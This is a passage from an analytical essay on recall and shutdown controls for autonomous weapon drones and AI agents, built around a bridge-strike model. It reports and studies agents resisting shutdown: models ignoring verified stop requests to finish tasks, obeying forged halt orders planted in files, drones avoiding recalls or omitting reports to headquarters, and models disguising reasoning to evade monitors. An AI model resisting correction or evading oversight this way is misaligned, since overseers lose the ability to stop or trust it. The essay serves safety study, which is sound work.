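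Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, discusses a similar problem with jamming. Oktenli wants an autonomous weapon to lose permission to attack as soon as its evidence degrades, and to regain it only after the evidence has been reliable for some time. One objection is that an enemy could then create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that letting a weapon keep full authority on degraded evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission", and proposes that it keep lesser permissions, such as navigating, tracking or repositioning.

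A middle course like this also helps at the bridge. After a suspect recall in the 0.6 row, striking is worth about 1 and stopping 0. If the drone could circle until it got a reliable answer from headquarters, it would strike in the 85% of cases where the column is coming and spare the bridge in the rest, for an average of 8.5. Asking is therefore better if the delay reduces that average by less than about 7.5 points. This is the waiting move from the off-switch game. Asking fails if the enemy can also jam or forge the answer, or if the column reaches the river first.

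### What authentication changes

Headquarters can attach a digital signature to each recall. It computes the signature with a secret key, and the drone checks it with a matching public key that can't be used to make new signatures. The signed text should include the mission and the time, or an enemy could record yesterday's genuine recall and broadcast it again today.

A signature check lets the drone distinguish genuine recalls from forged ones. A verified recall has the original error rate of 0.02, so the chance that the purpose holds after one is 0.16, and the drone stops. It can ignore a recall that fails the check, so the average returns to 8.57 however many forgeries the enemy sends. Radio damage can make a genuine recall fail the check. If one in ten did, the average would be 8.11, still about twice the value of ignoring all recalls.

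If an enemy would forge a recall only while its column is still coming, a failed check is evidence that the column is coming. An enemy who had turned back and wanted the bridge destroyed could exploit this by sending forgeries meant to fail the check.

Authenticating recalls with signatures removes false ones sent by an enemy but not those sent by a confused staff. A signature only identifies who sent a recall, so a commander who is wrong about the column will still sign a mistaken one. Both kinds of false recall have the same effect in the table. Signatures also fail if the enemy captures the secret key.

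Some stop controls work well without any of this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has handled stopping machines, begins with the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, because the danger is easy to see and stopping is generally safe. Still, people sometimes press it for no reason and injure riders, and sometimes nobody presses it when it is needed. In February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and he later died. A weapon's recall can't be open to everyone, because the enemy would use it.

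Perez argues that regulators should also require external layers that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside an agent. For the drone, this could mean wiring verified recalls straight to the flight controls. Under a completion reward, this wiring meant the policy could score higher by keeping recalls from arriving. Under the end-state reward, flying out of radio range would lower the average from 8.57 to 4, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding recalls. But if the wired receiver accepts forged recalls at the 0.6 rate, the average with the radio working falls to 3.35, and flying out of range again scores higher, so a hard-wired stop needs authentication as much as a learned one does.

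An end-state reward never makes obedience absolute, because the value of obeying a recall depends on what the recall indicates about the column. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a different kind of command, an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Perez describes a proof that no ordinary scale of values can make disobeying such a command always wrong, since the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Designers who want disobedience to be always wrong have to rank the command above every other objective. At the bridge, they would have to accept that the agent obeys mistaken recalls too.

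### Language models and signed stop requests

The closest large experiment on authenticated recalls is on language models doing software work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop partway through recordings of AI agents doing a job, then observed what a model did next. They tested seven models on 50 jobs from each of three collections, with six different requests at ten points in each job, or 63,000 tests in total. The collections were bugs in real software, command-line tasks, and recorded sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent.

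The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the request's signature to be checked. Its instructions identified the trusted operator's key. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to carry on with the job. Non-compliance was 0.8% on the software bugs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developer sessions.

One of the six requests resembles a recall after the purpose has lapsed. Its stated reason was that the team that wanted the work had cancelled it and would not use the changes. The other requests had different reasons or none. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests, on two of the collections, without signatures or any way to check them.

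| Non-compliance (%) | Bugs, with checks | Command line, with checks | Developer sessions, with checks | Bugs, no checks | Command line, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task cancelled | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Human overseer orders a halt | 0.63 | 2.21 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Plain request to stop | 0.57 | 1.70 | 2.75 | 6.0 | 23.7 |
| Production emergency | 0.66 | 6.08 | 2.40 | 2.9 | 18.3 |
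| Scheduled shutdown | 1.00 | 6.36 | 1.17 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Budget nearly used up | 1.46 | 4.37 | 1.23 | 20.6 | 31.1 |

With checks available, models failed to comply with the cancellation notice least often in all three collections, but the gap to the next request was between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. This result is consistent with models stopping more readily once the work has lost its point, though the requests differed in tone and apparent sender as well as in reason. Without checks, models failed to comply with the overseer's order least often, which suggests that the apparent sender mattered at least as much as the reason. They failed to comply with the budget warning most often, and some took it as a cue to hurry. Kimi K3 wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

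Non-compliance rose in most cases when the checks were removed. On the command-line tasks, it rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because a response that neither stopped nor continued counted as non-compliant only in the tests without checks. The share of responses that clearly stopped is a fairer comparison. On these tasks, it fell from 73.9% to 52.5% for Qwen and from 93.9% to 77.0% for Fable 5, but rose from 71.5% to 93.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

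Biyani and colleagues also planted the overseer's order in files and query results that the models read during a job, again with no way to check it. A model that stops for such a message has obeyed a forged order. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 planted requests, Grok 4.6 for 15 and GPT-5.6 Sol for 12. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none, though Qwen was also the worst at obeying real requests on the command-line tasks. An agent that can't tell real stop orders from forged ones has to either obey some forged orders or ignore some real ones, which is the dilemma from the bridge table.

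In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. Some of these models explained that the unfinished job came first, which is closer to the reasoning a completion reward would encourage than to doubt about the sender. On the command-line tasks, the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, but few of the models that gave this explanation had used the check.

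The most relevant finding for weapons is that agents made both errors when they had no way to verify an order. It is less clear whether signatures would prevent both. On the software bugs and command-line tasks, every completed check confirmed a genuine request, so those tests don't show whether a model would reject a forgery after a failed check. The experiment also provides little evidence about end-state rewards, since the researchers didn't vary how the models were trained. Continuing a cancelled software job is also a milder error, since it wastes effort, whereas a late strike on the bridge loses 50 points.

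The researchers blocked the models' commands, so the models couldn't affect whether a stop request arrived. They note that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never sending a stop request. A drone that learned to fly where recalls can't reach it would pass the same test.

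## When the agent trusts its own reading of the purpose over the recall

The drone stops after a genuine recall partly because it starts out only 90% sure that the column is still coming. Suppose instead that it is 99.9% sure and nothing else changes. Headquarters is as reliable as before, and nobody forges anything. Out of 100,000 missions, headquarters now sends 1,998 recalls by mistake and 95 for good reason, so after a recall

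P(purpose holds | recall) = (0.999 × 0.02) / (0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.95) ≈ 0.95

The recall is authentic and the agent takes it into account, but it lowers the agent's estimate only from 0.999 to 0.95. A strike is then worth about 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = +7, so the drone destroys the bridge. It would stop only if the estimate fell below 5/6, or about 0.83.

If the drone's initial estimate is above about 0.996, it strikes despite every recall. Headquarters would have to cut its mistaken recalls from one mission in 50 to fewer than one in 210 to stop a drone that is 99.9% sure.

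If the agent's estimate of 0.999 is accurate, ignoring every recall averages 9.94 points, slightly more than the 9.79 from obeying every recall. But if the column turns back in one mission out of ten, the drone still ignores every recall and averages 4 points, when obeying would average 8.57. The recall can't correct the agent's error, because the agent weighs the recall against the same wrong estimate.

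### A better view of the road

A trained policy could behave as if it were 99.9% sure because the simulated column turned back only once in a thousand episodes, or because the developers improved the drone.

So far, the drone has been unable to see the column. Suppose the developers add a camera that detects armour on the road in 99% of the missions where the column is coming, and falsely detects it in 1% of the missions where the column has turned back. In 1,000 missions, the camera detects armour 892 times, and the column is coming in 891 of them. One sighting therefore raises the estimate from 0.9 to 0.999.

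If the drone strikes whenever it sights armour and ignores recalls, it averages 8.86 points. If it strikes on sighting armour but obeys recalls, it averages 8.73. Without the camera, its best average was 8.57. Training on the end-state reward would therefore teach the drone to ignore recalls once it has seen tanks. The developers would see a higher score, but headquarters could no longer stop the drone.

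Now suppose the enemy leaves inflatable tanks on the road when the real column withdraws, so that the camera gives a false sighting in half of those missions.

| Average points | Camera works as in training | Enemy uses decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on a sighting, ignore recalls | 8.86 | 6.41 |
| Strike on a sighting unless recalled | 8.73 | 8.61 |

Obeying recalls loses 0.13 points when the camera works and gains 2.20 when the enemy uses decoys. Obeying is better when the chance of decoys is more than about one in 18. An agent trained without decoys has no way to learn this.

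### When the human makes mistakes

The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to defer to a human who knows best. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when that reason fails. Their human picks the better option with some probability and the worse one otherwise. The probability can differ between good and bad actions. Their proof implies that acting without asking beats waiting when

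(chance the action is good) × (chance the human wrongly blocks it) × (average gain)

is larger than

(chance the action is bad) × (chance the human rightly blocks it) × (average loss)

For the drone without a camera, the upper product is 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.18 and the lower one is 0.1 × 0.95 × 50 = 4.75, so it should wait. At 99.9% confidence, the products are about 0.20 and 0.05, so it should act. Headquarters is equally competent in both cases, but the more confident agent expects so few bad strikes that the occasional mistaken recall outweighs the bad strikes that recalls would prevent.

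Benavoli and colleagues find it artificial that this model treats a human error as the choice of someone who wants the worst outcome. In their signalling-game version, people err mostly when options are similar in value, because they have trouble telling them apart. A headquarters like that would send most of its mistaken recalls when striking and holding back were about equally good, so obeying them would do little harm. But headquarters can also err because its information is out of date, and those mistakes can be of any size.

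In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows each order literally. But the robot does worse if its model leaves out something the person cares about or misjudges how reliable the person is. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

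Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) is more pessimistic. CIRL models, which are related to the off-switch game, describe a robot that learns a person's goals while working for them. Carey built examples in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The robot still learns from people, but it learns the wrong thing from the command. Carey argued for shutdown systems that need only one small, verified component to work, so that they don't depend on the entire reward function and all the robot's starting beliefs being correct.

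*The Veto Variable* describes the extreme case, an agent it calls "settled". Such an agent doesn't expect overrides to teach it anything useful or catch its errors, so it sees an override only as a loss, whatever its goal. The drone that is 99.9% sure is close to settled about the column, but it could still value recalls if it expected headquarters to notice that it had aimed at the wrong bridge.

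As the agent becomes more certain, the incentives of the completion reward return in a milder form. If developers wire recalls straight to the flight controls, the drone that is 99.9% sure can raise its average from 9.79 to 9.94 by flying out of radio range. Caring about the right outcome doesn't remove this incentive. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent whose goal is human welfare has a reason not to harm people but may still have a reason to influence the few who hold the override. The drone, for example, could leave anything that might prompt a recall out of its reports to headquarters.

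An agent may not act on this incentive, though. *The Veto Variable* concedes that it establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, and that researchers dispute whether real systems are settled in this sense. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that agents may have several goals, one of which could be respect for what people want. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked, even though it would rather eat it. Thorstad also points out that most of the stubborn resistance in the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues came from one model. An instruction to comply in the user's message cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4.

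### Nelson at Copenhagen

Military doctrine has a similar problem. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* expects soldiers to follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation, then to act on the commander's intent and report as soon as they can.

The most famous case of ignoring a recall is Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson's at Copenhagen on 2 April 1801. Nelson was attacking the Danish line with part of a British fleet, while Admiral Sir Hyde Parker, the commander-in-chief, was some miles away with the rest. Parker could see little through the smoke except that some of Nelson's ships had run aground and were flying distress signals. After about three hours of fighting, Parker signalled to discontinue the action. Nelson acknowledged the signal but did not repeat it to the other ships, and kept his own signal for close action flying. In the popular story, he held a telescope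 to his blind eye and said he could not see Parker's signal, though some historians doubt this. The Danish fire weakened, and the battle ended in a truce that afternoon.

Historians disagree about what Parker meant. In Robert Southey's 1813 biography of Nelson, Parker reasons that Nelson will disregard the signal if he is able to go on, and can use it as an excuse to retreat if he isn't. On that account, the signal gave Nelson permission to leave, and he did not disobey it by staying. But Parker addressed it to the whole fleet. Captain Edward Riou, who commanded the frigates, took it as an order and was killed by heavy fire as he turned away. The signal is a poor model for a recall system because, even if Parker meant it as permission, some captains read it as an order.

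If it was an order, Nelson had a good reason to ignore it. He could see, as Parker couldn't, that the Danish guns were weakening and that a retreat would take damaged ships through a narrow channel past a fort that was still firing. Several of Nelson's ships ran aground when they moved off after the truce.

But neither admiral knew that Britain had already lost much of its reason to fight. Britain wanted to break up a league of northern powers led by Tsar Paul I of Russia. Conspirators had murdered Paul in St Petersburg about ten days earlier, and his successor soon made peace with Britain. The news reached Copenhagen only after the battle. Nelson read the battle correctly, but nothing he could see there would have told him about the tsar. Similarly, a drone that can see tanks on a road can't tell from them that the two governments have just agreed to a ceasefire.

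### Whether a weapon should have the same latitude

One good argument for giving a weapon agent Nelson's latitude is that headquarters may be working from old information. Its staff might believe the column has turned back and send a signed recall while the drone's camera shows tanks a few minutes from the river. If the drone obeys, the tanks cross. The commander would have wanted the strike, and would say so if there were time to ask. An agent that obeys the recall follows the commander's words but defeats the commander's purpose, which is the kind of failure that doctrine built on intent is supposed to prevent. By the table's values, obeying each such recall loses 10 points.

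Doctrine offers less support for ignoring a recall than it first appears to. *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 U.S. Army monograph by Ryan, describes initiative as independent action in the absence of orders and within the higher commander's intent. A soldier who leaves an outdated plan is filling a gap the commander didn't foresee, but a recall leaves no such gap because it is usually the commander's most recent decision. Ignoring it in the name of intent means claiming to know what the commander wants now better than the commander does, which Nelson could perhaps claim about the battle but not about the war.

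Ryan also warns that people who make decisions locally can be short-sighted and overlook how their actions affect others outside their area. A drone over a bridge has a narrow view and might not detect that a friendly patrol has reached the far bank, or that a neighbouring brigade now plans to cross there.

The scoring is also a reason for caution. A drone that wrongly stops gives up 10 points, and the commander may be able to send another, while a wrong strike loses 50 and can't be undone. The risk grows with scale, because Nelson was a single officer but an air force might run the same policy on a thousand drones. If decoys fool that policy, they can fool every drone on the same night, and the recall may be the only way left to limit the damage.

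Nelson's case also differs from a drone's in who answers for the result. When Nelson ignored the signal, he knew the Royal Navy could court-martial him if he got it wrong. A commander whose drone overrides a recall would have to answer for a strike the commander had tried to stop.

These arguments are weaker if the agent's view is better and the enemy can't interfere with it. For example, a missile defending a ship from another missile may have an excellent radar track and only seconds to act. Giving the drone latitude is harder to justify in the bridge case, because it can't observe most of the facts that would justify a recall.

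### Recalls for reasons outside the purpose

So far, a recall has been either a sign that the column has turned back or a mistake. But headquarters can have good reasons to call off a strike while the column is still coming. Refugees may be on the bridge. The government may have agreed to a ceasefire, or may fear that the strike will bring another country into the war. Engineers may have found a fault in the drone's software. In each case, the agent can be right about the purpose and still be wrong to strike.

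The end-state reward in the bridge table has no term for any of them. A policy trained on it treats a recall to protect refugees as a headquarters error, because obeying gives up a strike that would have scored +10. Suppose headquarters sends such a recall in 10 of every 1,000 missions. The drone without a camera still stops, but only because most recalls mean that the column has gone. The drone with a camera reports a sighting and is then recalled in about 29 of every 1,000 missions, and the column is really coming in 28 of those. A strike in these cases has an expected reward of about +8, so the drone attacks, even when the refugees are on the bridge.

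Developers should account for harm to civilians in the reward, but they cannot include every reason a government might have for calling off an attack, some of which won't exist until after the drone is built.

International law makes some of these reasons binding. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. The same duty applies if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it.

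This comparison depends partly on the commander's purpose. While the column is coming, destroying the bridge offers a large military advantage. Once the column has turned back, most of that advantage is gone, and civilian harm that was lawful to risk an hour earlier may become excessive. An agent trained only on whether the bridge is down would miss this change. But the rule can also require the agent to stop while the purpose still holds, so an agent that follows the purpose perfectly could break the rule.

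The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, sets out when a weapon must stop. Scharre (2023) prints the text with comments in *NOTEWORTHY*. Testing has to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes that the 2023 version added the limit on area. The new version also softened the standard for testing, which previously had to "ensure" the result.

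This clause covers a drone that has run out of time or strayed from its area, but it doesn't directly address one that has been recalled while it could still finish within its limits. Other parts of the directive come closer, requiring that operators have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions and that the department be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But a drone flying exactly as planned towards a bridge that the commander now wants to keep isn't obviously showing unintended behaviour. A revised directive could settle this with one sentence on recalls.

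The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to warn against a hasty update and ask what would offset the risks. He credited the existing procedures with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

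The memorandum calls for AI that is both "steerable" and "controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is what a reward is for. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which would include a recall. The two can conflict. In the camera example, training made the drone better at pursuing its objective but also made it ignore recalls. The memorandum doesn't rank one above the other. It requires that no company be able to disable a system the military depends on, so the power to recall a weapon would have to stay with the government.

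### Accepting a recall whatever the agent's estimate

One response is to design the agent to accept a genuine recall whether or not it agrees, and to use its own judgement for everything else. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and several have tried to build this in without relying on the agent's doubts.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five separate scores. From highest to lowest rank, they are for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. With strikes worth between −50 and +10, a weight of about 200 on deference would be enough in the simplest case. The agent would score +200 for waiting and −200 for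 acting alone, and this 400-point difference means it scores higher by waiting even if it is certain about the column. Finite weights are enough because Nayebi caps the task's value.

The agent defers whatever the human's error rate, so the proof also covers the unreliable humans in the model by Wängberg and colleagues. However, Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. Guaranteeing that people benefit overall requires two further assumptions. The human must switch the agent off whenever the available evidence makes stopping the better choice, and shutting down at the outset must not be harmful on average. A distracted operator would break the first assumption, and an aircraft that falls on a town when it shuts down could break the second.

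Weapons raise a more practical difficulty, because Nayebi's agent waits for a human decision whenever it can. A drone that lost its radio link over the bridge might circle until it ran out of fuel, unless its designers had decided in advance to treat silence as approval.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) keeps the original goal but changes how training scores the agent's actions. The agent can refuse a recall without penalty. Each action's score is the reward it would be expected to earn if the agent refused the recall, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts.

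This solves a problem with the completion reward, where the bonus for obeying had to match exactly what the agent gave up. Suppose the bonus is 0.01. Waiting over the bridge and accepting recalls scores 1.01, which is the 1 that a drone refusing recalls would earn, plus the bonus. Diving early to avoid recalls scores at most 0.96, because the early dive misses one time in twenty. The agent receives its score when it chooses, before anyone knows whether a recall will come, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking recalls. The method works with nearly any goal, including one that ignores the commander's purpose. In Hudson's experiments, it produced the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds. A version written into the prompt sharply reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

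The method assumes that recalls arrive through designated channels, that refusing one carries no penalty, and that the agent optimizes only for its immediate score. It also assumes that every way of blocking recalls carries at least a small penalty, because otherwise the agent would be indifferent between blocking them and letting them through. The agent must also be able to refuse, at least in training, and a military might reasonably hesitate to build a weapon that can refuse a recall, even one trained not to.

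Microsoft has tried something similar in writing. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published in THE Journal that month. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The code covers Microsoft's own models, not weapons. It relies on training to turn a written ranking into reliable behaviour, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Biyani and colleagues' tests of signed stop requests give reason for caution, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still put the task first.

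Thorstad warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make an agent worse at its work. Accepting every recall imposes only a small tax at the bridge, where the drone gives up 18 good strikes in 1,000 missions, or 0.18 points per mission. As with a hard-wired stop, the loss grows quickly if an enemy can forge recalls, so the rule should cover only recalls that the drone can verify.

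The rule also doesn't help when headquarters misses the column's retreat or the enemy jams the recall. The drone then has to rely on its own reading of the purpose, and whether it spares the bridge depends on how well its reward captured what the commander wanted.

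## Writing the commander's intent in a form that can be scored

So far, the simulator has looked up the value of each strike in a table. In practice, someone has to turn the commander's written intent into code that scores each finished simulated flight. Anything the code leaves out has no effect on what the drone learns.

To make intent machine-readable, researchers have tried dividing orders into fixed fields, writing weighted formulas, setting rules about the sequence of events, and using ordinary language. Most wanted software that could plan, simulate or assess operations, so it is an inference that their methods also apply to the bridge drone's reward.

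### Orders in fixed fields

In the 1990s, the Pentagon was developing large simulated battles in which software "virtual commanders" led some of the units. Human officers were meant to send them orders through the army's normal command systems. *Communication Mission-Type Orders to Virtual Commanders* (Kleiner, Carey and Beach, 1998) explains that status reports and artillery requests translated easily because they already consisted of separate fields. The commander's intent was free text, and nobody had a simple and accurate way to translate it automatically. The paper proposes that commanders fill in a matrix of who, what, when, where and why, using only terms that doctrine defines, so that the simulation can process each term predictably.

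They demonstrated this on the intent paragraph of an American corps order from an exercise set in Korea. They edited the paragraph from 417 words to 214, and the matrix version has fewer than 100. Some of the cut text was emphasis, which they thought a commander should convey face to face. But the original also gave the reason a South Korean corps had to pass north, which was to restore the pre-war demarcation line between the two Koreas. The matrix includes securing the passage lanes and completing the passage, but omits the line. If a ceasefire had already restored the line, a virtual commander working from the matrix would have had no reason to stop.

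The entries in the "why" column are themselves military tasks, such as "link-up", "defeat" and "protect". For the bridge, the entry would probably be "block the enemy column" and would not mention the brigade's advance.

Later work made these languages more expressive. Hieb and Schade (2007) found no well-established way to model command intent and developed a formal grammar for it. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes CADET, a planning program whose developers attached an intent to each task, so artillery could fire either to suppress an enemy or to destroy it. CADET could also let a unit disengage once it had worn the enemy down to a set level, short of destroying it.

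Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, argue that systems need more than shared terms. Two systems can both use the word "breakthrough" and still produce different answers about whether one succeeded, because one counts the forces left in the objective area and the other compares combat power. An order therefore has to include the formula for success. They also distinguish between objectives to accomplish and outcomes to avoid. Destroying the bridge is an objective and the column's crossing is an outcome to avoid, so code that checks only whether the bridge was destroyed rewards task completion.

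Newer planning systems read the prose directly. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), text analysis extracts the higher commander's intent from the written order, but the commander uses their own judgement to identify any further tasks needed to achieve it. *IFPV* (2026) describes software that turns a mission in ordinary language into plans made of timestamped actions, such as moving to a waypoint or launching a weapon, and tests them against a simulated opponent. A drone that received only such a plan would have no information about why it was launching a weapon.

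### A weighted formula

Staff officers can also list the conditions the commander wants and give each one a weight. The computer then adds up the weights of the conditions that hold. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) used a score like this to test RAID, a program that predicted enemy moves for a human commander. The score combined progress towards the objective, enemy killed, and friendly and civilian casualties avoided. The researchers tuned the weights for each type of mission, and operational experts reviewed them.

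The end state at the bridge has two conditions. Let N be 1 if no enemy armour is across the river at dawn, and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if the brigade can advance should the way be clear, and 0 otherwise. A suitable reward is

R = 10N + 50A

| Situation at dawn | N | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column kept coming, bridge destroyed | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Column kept coming, bridge intact | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Column turned back, bridge destroyed | 1 | 0 | 10 |
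| Column turned back, bridge intact | 1 | 1 | 60 |

A is 1 whenever the column keeps coming, because the way isn't clear and the brigade has no advance to lose. Destroying the bridge therefore gains 10 points if the column is coming and loses 50 if it has turned back, as in the original table. The formula includes neither the strike nor the recall, so a recall still matters only as evidence.

Few commanders think in numbers like the weight of 50 on A, but a rough figure is enough when the radio works. Striking unless recalled is then the best policy for any weight between about 2 and about 1,760, so an officer who wrote 20 or 200 would train the same behaviour. The number matters more if the drone knows its radio is dead, because it should then strike only if the weight is below 90.

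Leaving out a condition does more damage. Suppose the officer knows only the near reason and writes R = 10N. Destroying the bridge after the column has left then scores 0. After a recall there is still a 16% chance that the column is coming, so a strike has an expected reward of 1.6, while stopping has an expected reward of 0. The drone learns to ignore recalls, just as it would under a completion reward, even though the developers rewarded the purpose they were given. The formula has to include a term that lowers the score for a pointless strike. Even a 2-point penalty for using up the drone would be enough here.

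Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, propose a more ambitious weighting scheme, SYNTHComm. They argue that a human veto just before a strike comes too late, because by then the software has positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that limit the human's choices. They would build the commander's intent into the software from the start.

Their essay, which Breaking Defense published in May, represents an agent's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies, A(f). The slow components stand for lasting elements such as intent, and the fast ones for reactions to events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component to produce the governed behaviour, S(f). The essay doesn't explain how to assign a frequency to a decision such as diving on a bridge, or how to derive W from a written intent. It also defines S as the system's actual behaviour in the text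 but as supervisory constraints in a figure caption. Annett and Giordano claim that the scheme keeps behaviour aligned with the mission as conditions change, but they report no test. A recall would be difficult for the scheme to handle because it suddenly changes something the scheme treats as slow.

### Temporal logic and reward machines

A formula that checks only the situation at dawn gives the same score to a strike one minute before a recall and one minute after it. If the commander cares about the difference, the reward has to depend on the order of events.

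Temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A rule for recalls could be

always (recall → always not strike)

Under this rule, the drone must never strike once a recall has arrived. The commander or staff supply the rule, and the computer checks the record of a flight against it. The result is only true or false, so developers still have to decide how many points to deduct for a violation.

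*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) combines sequences of events with numerical rewards. A reward machine is a set of states connected by transitions. Events trigger the transitions, and each transition has a reward. The machine can express sequences, loops and conditions, including properties typical of temporal logic. The learning algorithm has access to the reward's structure, so it can learn from less experience.

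Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, define the machine formally as

M = ⟨U, P, u₀, u_A, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

U is the set of states, P the set of possible events, u₀ the starting state and u_A the final one. The function δᵤ gives the next state, based on the current state and the events observed. The function δᵣ gives the reward for moving from one state to another. In their definition, reaching the final state earns 1 and every other move earns 0. With "bridge destroyed" as the final event, that would be a completion reward, so the bridge order needs different values:

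| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike wanted | Bridge destroyed | Finished | +10 |
| Strike wanted | Column has turned back | Strike cancelled | 0 |
| Strike wanted | Recall received | Strike cancelled | 0 |
| Strike cancelled | Bridge destroyed | Finished | −50 |

If the bridge is still standing at dawn, the episode ends with a score of 0. The simulator can trigger the column's transition even though the drone can't see the column.

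Here a recall is evidence about the column and also changes the reward. A strike after a recall always scores −50, so even a drone that is 99.9% sure the column is coming learns to obey. The same rule covers refugees on the bridge or a ceasefire, if headquarters finds out and sends a recall. The very confident drone can still gain by flying out of radio range. Changing the event from "recall received" to "recall sent" removes this incentive, as it did with the penalty added to the completion reward. Flying out of range then averages only 8.74 points, less than staying and obeying.

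The machine handles only the changes that its author foresaw and wrote transitions for. Suppose the column leaves the road and heads for a ford upstream. Destroying the bridge would no longer stop it, but none of the listed events has occurred, so a strike still scores +10. Or suppose the column turns back, then resumes its advance an hour later. The machine has no transition from "strike cancelled" back to "strike wanted", so the drone would lose 50 points for a strike that the commander wants.

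The weighted formula handles the ford better because it scores where the column ends up. If the column crosses at the ford, destroying the bridge gains nothing. Developers could combine the two methods, using the formula to score the end of the flight and the machine to handle recalls. With any of these methods, the policy can learn about fords only if the simulator contains them.

### When the machine registers the wrong event

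Some agents also use the reward machine's current state as a kind of memory when choosing actions. These agents need a labelling function, code that turns raw observations into events such as "recall received". Nodari and Cerutti tested what happens when the function's output is wrong.

Their motivating example is a small drone that enters a compound to confirm that a wanted person is there, following a plan based on an informant's account. The experiment used two simple grid worlds, and the reward machines described both tasks perfectly, so it tested misread events but not a lying informant. For each world, they trained ten agents without errors. They then corrupted a share of the labelling function's outputs by removing or replacing an event, and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes.

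In one world, the agent presses a button and then looks for a cookie that appears in one of two rooms. It always succeeded when no outputs were corrupted, but its success rate fell to 84% when 10% were corrupted and to 61% at 30%. The failed episodes ran out of time. In the other world, a sign tells the agent which symbol to reach. The agent still succeeded 97% of the time at 30% corruption, but every failure came from reaching the wrong symbol. A single error while the agent read the sign could make it pursue the wrong goal for the rest of the episode, even if every later output was correct.

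The bridge machine has the same weakness. One false "recall received" cancels the strike for good, and one missed recall leaves the strike in force. Nodari and Cerutti think the success rate in the second world is high partly because random errors rarely occur at the decisive moment. An enemy would cause errors at that moment, so success rates measured with random errors probably overstate how well such a drone would do in war.

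### Goals in ordinary language

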